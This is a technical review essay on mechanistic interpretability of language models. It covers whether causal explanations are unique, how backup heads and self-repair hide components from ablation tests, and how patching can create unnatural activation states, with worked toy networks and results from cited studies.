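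The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because each passed every swap. But some may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Yet if one layer passes a value on to the next, both layers hold it. A network could also compute the intermediate steps of two algorithms and use both. On Lewis's view, two such explanations could each give true information about the same causal history.

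### Alignments that fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without the limit, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that each output can be produced by some activation.

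If the activations still contain the whole input, a powerful enough alignment can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after a swap, and insert an activation that makes the network produce that output. The alignment then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

In practice, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the indirect object task with untrained language models, whose weights were random. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task even after training. A perfect score is no evidence that a model follows an algorithm if an untrained model can get the same score.

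Keeping to rotations, for which the proof does not hold, is a sensible default. But there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a rotation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The improved scores in the benchmark competition raise the same worry, and Arad and colleagues ask for more checks that the variables are really in the model.

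One check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does. Sutter and colleagues found that the alignments needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that this check could work. So even if an algorithm can always be made to fit, how easily it fits may still be evidence about the network.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

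Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without first working out how either one works. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test a pair of models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then compare the models' internal activations. The score is 1 if a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

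Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged only 0.01, even though all the networks gave nearly the same answers.

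On the indirect object task, pairs made up of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 for pairs of GPT-2 models and 0.92 for pairs of Pythia models. This fits earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. But a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. If a small model and a large one work in the same way, researchers could save a great deal of effort by studying the small one.

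The results suggest that activations can distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs. But the problem that Méloux and colleagues found remains, because the test for language models starts from a known circuit. If many circuits are equally good, the researcher has to choose one before deciding which components are safe to alter, and the score may depend on that choice.

### Must there be one right explanation?

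Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a unique ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, given in terms of the structures it has learned. They judge other explanations by how closely the intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, which would rule out many explanations that only reproduce its outputs. However, the more closely an explanation matches every activation, the closer it gets to the full computation. That computation is unique but too large to understand, and there could be several good simplifications of it.

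Méloux and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. On this view, having several explanations is no more troubling than having both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Which view is right seems to depend on whether the rival explanations predict different results for any possible intervention. Suppose on one account of the XOR network a certain neuron does nothing, while on another it holds an intermediate value. Both accounts can have perfect IIA if researchers test each one only on the neurons it uses. Researchers could tell the accounts apart by changing the disputed neuron. If the output changes, the first account is at best incomplete.

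Méloux and colleagues' networks are small enough that researchers could test each of the 159 alignments against the interventions that the others suggest and count how many pass. If just one passed, or several that differed only in wording, the problem would simply be that the present tests are too weak. If many passed and seemed to describe different algorithms, yet predicted the same result for every intervention, no experiment of this kind could favour one, and there would be little reason to insist on a single explanation. Nobody can list all the rival accounts of a large language model, but two teams could explain the same behaviour independently and then test each other's accounts.

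## When removing a component changes nothing

Mueller argues that it is often a mistake to conclude that a component played no part in producing an output because removing it changed nothing. Most causal tests on networks check whether the output would have been different without some component, so they face the same difficult cases that Lewis did. An output may have several causes that were each enough to produce it, or a cause may have had a backup. The output may also depend on an intermediate step, and that step on the component, without the output depending on the component.

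### Two components that are each enough

Suppose that components $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. In the first network below, either component is enough to produce the output, as in a logical OR. In the second, the output needs both, as in a logical AND:

$$y = \min(1,\, a + b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The table compares them with a plain sum, $y = a + b$. The output in the corrupted run is 0 for all three.

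| Network | Clean run | Clean run, one component removed | Clean run, both removed | Corrupted run, one component restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither $a$ nor $b$ matters in the OR network, although together they produce the whole output. Restoring either one in the corrupted run shows that it matters. In the AND network, restoring one component at a time misses both, and removal is needed to find them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching in both directions, and Mueller agrees.

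Lewis had set cases like the OR network aside, and his later notion of influence doesn't help with this one, because the output stays at 1 if we halve or double $a$. The output depends on $a$ only if we change $b$ from its actual value of 1 to 0. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern working with Pearl, proposed definitions that allow such changes under certain restrictions. Halpern later preferred to say that $a$ and $b$ together are the cause and that each is part of it.

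Halpern's later description suits a network well, since removing the pair does change the output, but the pair is hard to find. Even GPT-2 small, with only 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million sets of three.

Mueller expects redundancy of this kind where two neurons feed a third that is already close to its maximum, so that the second input adds little. The two neurons need not have the same function. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, and both might help predict the names of countries. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but not on a more varied one, so testing on varied inputs is an easy way to find some of these cases.

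### A backup that switches on

In the next network, $b$ is a backup for $a$, and $d$ passes on the value of $a$:

$$a = 1, \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a), \qquad d = a, \qquad y = d + b.$$

In the clean run, $b$ is 0, $d$ is 1 and the output is 1. If we remove $a$, then $d$ falls to 0 but $b$ rises to 1, so the output is still 1. If we remove $d$ and leave $a$ alone, $b$ stays at 0 and the output falls to 0.

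This has the same structure as the case of the two assassins. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe it with one of the "neuron diagrams" that Lewis popularised, in which simple units either fire or don't. The first assassin taking aim is $a$, her bullet in mid-air is $d$, and the second assassin's shot is $b$.

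Lewis's chains work here as they did for the assassins. The output depends on $d$, which depends on $a$, and no chain leads from $b$ to the output. Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl's remedy of freezing the backup also works. If we hold $b$ at 0, its value in the clean run, and then remove $a$, the output falls to 0.

Mueller says that ablation would find the component that produced the output in such a case and miss only the backup. That is true of $d$ but not of $a$. If a backup makes up the whole loss, removing the component it replaces can't change the output, so Mueller's claim holds only when the backup is partial. For example, if $b$ were $0.7 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, removing $a$ would lower the output from 1 to 0.7. An experimenter would then notice $a$ but greatly underestimate its contribution.

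### How much of the loss networks make up

The first clear example came from GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the output and chose the eight strongest, which they called backup name mover heads. Four of these had closely resembled name movers even before the removal. The other four behaved differently, and two of them copied both names equally.

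Including these backup heads did not make the circuit complete. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They suspected the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too much on any one of them.

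Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar repair in a model trained without it. The model was a seven-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, when they removed an important attention layer in this way, a later attention layer added more to the logit of the model's original answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

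Some of the later MLPs changed too. They normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was missing. In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss from removing the layer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They measured

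$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

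Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this self-repair to a rescaling step, which doesn't require any other component to take over the removed head's role. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head directly adds 0.5 of this, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

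These results suggest that repair is usually partial, which supports Mueller's claim. But even partial repair can be misleading. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested both restoring and removing every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the same name task. Restoring one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing the same head from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th. Removal still detected the head, but the measured effect was almost nine times smaller than with restoration.

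Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between the two results an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect of removing} - \text{effect of restoring}.$$

The effect of removing a component minus the effect of restoring it is −1 for each component of the OR network, +1 for each component of the AND network, 0 for the sum, and −2.281 for this name mover. Restoring can also miss components that removal finds, so it isn't the better test overall. Nine other heads in the circuit help to detect which name occurs twice, and they are useful only when the rest of the circuit is working on the same sentence. Removing heads one at a time ranked all nine in the top 26, whereas restoring them ranked only one there.

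How closely the two directions agree also depends on the prompts. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Finding backups by removing something else first

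A backup is hard to find while the main component is working. In the example, $b$ is 0 in the clean run and removing it changes nothing, but removing a component with no connection to the output also changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can match on all the usual single-component measurements: the activation, the output's sensitivity to the component, and the effect of removing it.

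Their solution is to remove the main components and see which others become more important. They measured the effect of removing each head of GPT-2 small with and without the three name movers present, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

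Gong and colleagues also used the freezing remedy. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight known backup heads at their clean values lowered it by a further 0.57, and freezing instead the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by a further 0.90. These heads therefore account for some of the repair. But more than half of the original difference remains after the larger fall, so other parts of the network must also be keeping the right name ahead.

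The method seems less reliable outside this well-known circuit. Gong and colleagues tried it on 12 further test cases covering four kinds of head, and compared its ranking with how much repair each head did. The two agreed better than chance in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to know which components to remove first.

### Backups or counterweights?

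Repair might not involve backups at all. Suppose that a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever $a$ adds:

$$n = -0.7a, \qquad y = a + n.$$

With $a$ at 1, the output is 0.3. Removing $a$ takes away a direct contribution of 1, but the output falls by only 0.3 because $n$ no longer subtracts 0.7. No other component has switched on to compensate, although it looks as if the network has repaired 70% of the damage. Late MLPs seem to behave somewhat like this in the results from Chinchilla.

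Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the logits for the right and wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' activations in steps instead of removing the neurons. They moved the activations from the value for a true statement to the value for a false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the answer.

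The contribution of 68 of these parts changed roughly linearly with the main neurons' activation. For 52 of them, it moved in the opposite direction, so the part helped the right answer more, or hurt it less, as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights. Lines they fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. They argue that a backup would instead do nothing until the main signal had fallen far enough and then switch on. They also tested ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and the seven that followed a straight line were all counterweights.

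The straight lines are weaker evidence than they appear, because the backup in the earlier example, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, also follows a straight line as $a$ falls from 1 to 0. The two differ in the clean run, where $b$ contributes zero and the counterweight $n$ contributes a negative amount. Ahmad and colleagues can make this distinction for the clearest counterweight in each of the four language models, because each one lowered the right answer's score before any intervention.

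GPT-2 small seems to have both backups and counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 10, a documented backup head, contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers, which is roughly what a backup would do. Another documented backup, head 2 in layer 11, went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it was a counterweight in the intact model. Head 7 in layer 10 changed the most, from −1.25 to 0.27, though nobody had classed it as a backup. It is one of the two heads that normally lower the right name's score. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed.

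Layers also cancel part of each other's work in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The size of the reversal depended on how much the previous layer had written, so removing a layer would also remove some of the correction. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the results there, but it may explain some of the self-repair in newer models.

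It matters which explanation is right, because they differ over what the removed component did. If $a$ had a backup, $a$ produced the output, and the null result hides this. If $a$ had a counterweight, the small change after its removal accurately measures $a$'s total effect. Freezing $n$ at −0.7 before removing $a$ would give an effect of 1, but that is $a$'s direct effect, not a hidden part of its total effect. A researcher who freezes later components therefore needs to check whether they were active before the removal.

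### Has anyone found overdetermination?

Backup heads are cases of preemption, or something close to it. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where two active components are each enough to produce the output. He thought that causes in networks usually add up, so that removing any one of them has some effect.

Mueller argues that the problem also arises in practice, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and so discard those with a weak effect along with those that have none. He also doubts that missing a few components is harmless. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep missing the same kinds.

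*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence since then. They searched GPT-2 small for important connections twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. They classed a connection as part of an OR if they found it only by restoring, as part of an AND if they found it only by removing, and as part of a sum if they found it both ways. On the name task, removing a single OR connection had little effect on the output. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

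This looks like real overdetermination. Cutting the connection from one head to a later component doesn't change what the other heads compute, so a second head that feeds the same component can't have switched on in response. But the classification depends on the threshold for removing a connection, because a connection in a sum can look like part of an OR if its effect falls just below that threshold. Chen and colleagues found about equal numbers of the three kinds with one search method and far more sums with another. The sums also contributed much more to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so his question about large models is still open.

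### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's other problem is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. In an example he credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would have been safe without it.

We can write this as a small network. Let $c$ be 1 if the boulder starts to roll:

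$$t = c, \qquad g = c, \qquad k = \mathrm{ReLU}(t - g), \qquad y = 1 - k.$$

Here $t$ is the boulder bearing down on the hiker, $g$ is his ducking, $k$ is the boulder hitting him, and $y$ is his survival. With $c$ at 1, he survives, but if we also set $g$ to 0, he dies. If we set $c$ to 0, both $t$ and $g$ are 0 and he survives. No value of $c$ changes $y$, because $t$ and $g$ always cancel. Hall also describes an inert network of neurons, in which signals pass from one neuron to the next but nothing that happens at the start can affect whether the last neuron fires.

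Since Lewis never gave up transitivity, his theory counts the boulder among the causes of the hiker's survival. He did not see it as an objection that the hiker would have survived anyway, because the dictator, likewise, would have died anyway. In Lewis's defence, boulders generally kill hikers, so it sounds wrong to say that one caused a hiker to live, even if it did so here by making him duck.

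That defence is consistent, but the difficulty remains. In both the backup example and the hiker example, each event in the chain depends on the one before it, but the last doesn't depend on the first. Lewis therefore has to treat the examples alike, although most people want to say that $a$ caused the output and to deny that the boulder caused the hiker's survival.

Freezing doesn't distinguish them either. If we hold $t$ at 1 and then remove $c$, the hiker doesn't duck, the boulder hits him, and $y$ falls to 0, so by this test the boulder caused his survival. The test requires a boulder that bears down on him without ever having started to roll, which many people would reject as too far-fetched to count. In a network, however, the equivalent intervention is an ordinary patch, and the procedure gives no reason to exclude it. It therefore seems best to report both that the output doesn't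 depend on $c$ and that it would if $t$ were held at its clean value.

Mueller thinks that dependence in neural networks will usually fail to be transitive. Halpern gave two conditions that together guarantee transitivity for a chain from $A$ through $B$ to $C$. Each value of $B$ must result from some value of $A$, and every path from $A$ to $C$ must pass through $B$. The hiker example fails the second condition because the boulder also threatens him directly. A single neuron or head will rarely meet that condition, since signals can nearly always bypass it. The whole residual stream at a given layer would meet it, but is too large for us to learn much from it about what the network is doing.

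### Which links to keep

The problem affects what researchers include in a circuit. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists found a circuit containing a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit included nothing leading into this feature, so it did not show how the model computes the feature from the text.

Mueller repeated the search, but measured each component's effect on the layer 3 feature instead of the final prediction. This revealed features in layer 0 that respond to particular numbers. These feed features in layer 1 that respond to sequences of numbers, which feed features in layer 2 that respond to increasing sequences. A parallel route leads from features for commas to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the layer 3 feature mainly handles numbers, although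 the earlier study had described it as more general.

The search also found features that respond to numbered citations. Mueller suspects that these reflect his choice of texts, which contained many citations. A circuit soon becomes too large to understand if researchers keep every link that affects something later in the network, but keeping only the components that change the output may leave important features with no apparent cause in the circuit.

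Mueller recommends keeping at least some local links for predicting how a model will behave on new inputs, and says that output effects may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune it. Testing on varied texts should help discard links that matter only for one kind of text. He also advises treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it joins. This deals with most of the difficulty about transitivity, because a diagram can then correctly show that $c$ affects $g$ and that $g$ affects $y$ without implying that $c$ affects $y$. Patching $c$ can test whether it does.

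### Networks with known redundancy

Mueller proposes building small networks that contain overdetermination, preemption and non-transitive chains by design, so that researchers can check which methods find them. Existing test networks are mostly too simple for this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 networks that researchers often use to evaluate circuit-finding methods, all compiled from written instructions by a program called Tracr. In 99 of them, removing any component had the same effect as restoring it, to within 0.00001, on every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components rarely interact. A method could do very well on these networks and still miss every backup component in GPT-2.

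A better set would include the OR network, the backup and the counterweight, preferably hidden inside larger networks. The following procedure distinguishes the three in the simple forms given here, and could be tried on the larger ones:

1. Freeze all other components at their clean values, except those that merely pass on the value of the component being tested.
2. Remove the component. If the output now changes, the earlier null result was due to something that responds to the removal.
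3. Look at what the responding part contributed in the clean run. A backup contributed nothing, while a counterweight was already pulling the other way.
4. If the output still doesn't change, remove the component together with others that might do the same job. If the output changes only when several are missing, and removing any one of them alone does nothing, they overdetermine it.

Planted networks would show how often such a procedure gives the right answer. To find out how common each case is in models that nobody designed, researchers would have to run the procedure on large trained models, where the fourth step requires the most computation. Chen and colleagues found that interchangeable connections usually come from heads with the same function. This suggests that researchers could start with components that do similar things, which would leave far fewer combinations to test.

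## Whether an artificial internal state is a fair test

An experimenter who removes a component has to put some value in its place, and the network may then be in a state that no input would produce. A change in the output might show what the component normally does, or only how the network behaves in such a state. Which it shows depends on the replacement value and on how the change travels to the output.

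### Zero, the average, or a value from another input

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with 0, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary to the model. If a neuron's output normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers never received a 0 from it in training. The other usual replacements are the component's average output (mean ablation) and its output on another input (resample ablation).

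An average of natural states need not be a natural state. Suppose that two neurons together represent an angle $\theta$, such as the position of a clock's hand:

$$n_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad n_2 = \sin\theta.$$

Every natural state of the pair lies on a circle of radius 1. If all angles are equally common, each neuron averages 0, so mean ablation puts the pair at (0, 0), the centre of the circle. Here zero ablation does the same. Now suppose that a later unit computes

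$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |n_1| - |n_2|).$$

On the circle, $|n_1| + |n_2|$ is never less than 1, so $u$ is 0 for every input. At the centre, $u$ is 1. If the output depends on $u$, both kinds of ablation will change the output by activating a unit that is always inactive in normal use.

Resampling both neurons from the same input moves the pair to another point on the circle, but resampling only one can move it off the circle. If the pair is at (1, 0) and we take $n_2$ from an input where the pair is at (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Even a natural value for the whole pair may conflict with the rest of the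 network, which is still processing the original input. Testing one part always risks some artificiality, because the only swap that can never cause a conflict replaces everything, which is the same as running the network on the other input.

Curved regions also occur in real models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's activations for estimates of a mean from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line gave predictions that fitted the target distribution poorly, while moving them along the curve gave a much closer fit.

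Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by supplying false information or a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce the spoofing, they search for the constant that harms performance least. On the task of picking out the indirect object in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component with this constant caused 11% as much loss as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using a resampled value. If they are right, most of the damage that the usual methods measure comes from spoofing. However, the least harmful constant may be a value that the component never has, so this method does not guarantee a natural state.

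### How far the conclusions change

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda made an early comparison of two ways to corrupt the input. They added random noise to the vectors for the important words, or swapped those words for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". They then restored the clean activations of MLPs, five layers at a time, in a larger GPT-2 model that was recalling facts. The strongest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words.

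On the name task in GPT-2 small, noise and swaps picked out different attention heads. Noise also seemed to disrupt the heads that copy the right name. After a swap, these heads put more than half their attention on a single name, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that guide them brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that earlier results with noise were wrong.

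The result also depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Since a probability cannot go below zero, it had almost no room to fall further, so the probability could not reveal the two heads that lower that answer's score. The logit difference still revealed them.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found to reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated components or connections, replaced activations with averages or resampled values, and treated each position in the text separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging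 the logit differences first.

Some of these disagreements may not be errors. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders describe a tiny network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It uses information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, while zero ablation destroys it, so the two methods give different results on whether the connection that carries it belongs to the circuit. Zero ablation tests what the network needs to do the task at all, while resampling tests what makes its answer differ between inputs.

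Other choices are harder to defend in this way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Testing a circuit with every connection leaving its components, instead of only those the search selected, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but the extra connections are not part of the proposed circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a practical test, but reports that a stricter test, which uses varied natural activations instead of their average, was much harder to pass.

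Some findings depend little on the replacement value. The method Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads was 94% to 97% accurate across four replacement values, while removing heads one at a time scored from 60% with zero to 75% with the mean.

### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Patching a direction, instead of a whole component, raises a further problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden neurons:

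$$p = x, \qquad q = 0, \qquad r = x, \qquad y = 2q + r.$$

The value of $r$ carries the signal. The output ignores $p$, although $p$ varies with the input. The neuron $q$ is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not. To see the problem, we need only the plane of $p$ and $q$:

1. On the input 1, the state $(p, q)$ is (1, 0) and the output is 1. On the input 5, the state is (5, 0).
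2. Choose the direction halfway between the two axes, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A state's position along it is $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the input 1 and $5/\sqrt{2}$ for the input 5.
3. Run the network on 1, but move the state along $v$ until its position matches the one for 5. This adds (2, 2), so the state becomes (3, 2).
4. The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5.

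The network therefore seems to store $x$ along this direction. But replacing both neurons with their values for the input 5 gives (5, 0), and the output stays at 1. The direction distinguishes the inputs through $p$ but affects the output through $q$, which never changes in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction corresponding to which name comes first, once in an MLP and once in the residual stream. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which its neurons can vary have no effect on later layers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative figure means that the patch increased the difference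 in favor of the right name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that the tested weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a large effect, but patching the whole activation does not, and removing the ignored part of the direction eliminates most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as a real representation of the names' positions.

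### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that discarding the ignored part is a bad test. They apply it to $r$ in the three-neuron network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output is $2q + r$, so it stays the same when $r$ rises by twice as much as $q$ falls. The direction of $r$ partly overlaps with this ignored direction. With the overlap removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject $r$.

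Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in GPT-2's MLP counts as a finding, because patching it changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Measuring the effect as a percentage of the logit difference can mislead, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three that each removed about half the original difference could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, which learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

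Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that such directions are probably common in MLPs, and their search also succeeded in the residual stream (70%) and failed in the MLP (4%). But they regard this as a fact about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of axes, because a suitable rotation makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts. They also say that patching a direction can work if researchers have further evidence for that direction.

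Wu and colleagues seem right about the test, but the comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on it. If replacing everything in the MLP leaves the logit difference almost unchanged, the MLP is probably not the model's normal source of information about which name came first. In the small network, however, replacing all three hidden neurons gives 5, and so does patching the misleading direction, so the comparison reveals the problem only if the researcher has already separated $p$ and $q$ from $r$.

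### Activations that diverge from natural ones

Grant and colleagues tested three common interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from one another. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid. A divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, for example by responding only to whether a number is positive.

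In a small network they work through by hand, states of class A score 0.25 or 0.5, and states of class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B states raises its score to 0.5, but only through a unit that is inactive on every natural state. The effect disappears when they move the patched state to the nearest point between the two A states, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural region. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the point they reach is the average of the two A states, which the network also scores 0.

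The same patch can also appear harmless in one context and not in another. In an extended version of the network, it leaves the answer at A until another input reaches 0.75, after which the answer becomes a third class, C. Without the patch, the answer becomes C only if that input is above 1.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment to produce states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. In an artificial task with ten classes, this cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also did better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

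Distance alone is a poor guide to whether an artificial state is a fair test. *reward-lens* flags activations by their distance from the average, scaled by how much they normally vary, and calls a flagged activation "pernicious" if the patch also has a large effect. But a real cause has a large effect too. And in the circle example, the centre is not a natural state, yet its distance is 0 because it is the average, while every natural state scores 1.41. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a misleading patch to a direction need not be unusually large. In the three-neuron network, the two natural states are 4 apart, but the patch moves the state by only 2.83.

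Measuring how far activations are from the clean ones can rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared two neighbouring positions in a text given to the Gemma 3 model. Before patching, the activations at both positions were almost identical to the clean ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's confidence, while patching the other restored none. General disruption would presumably have affected both, although a dormant pathway at the position where patching worked could still explain the difference.

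### Features that interfere with one another

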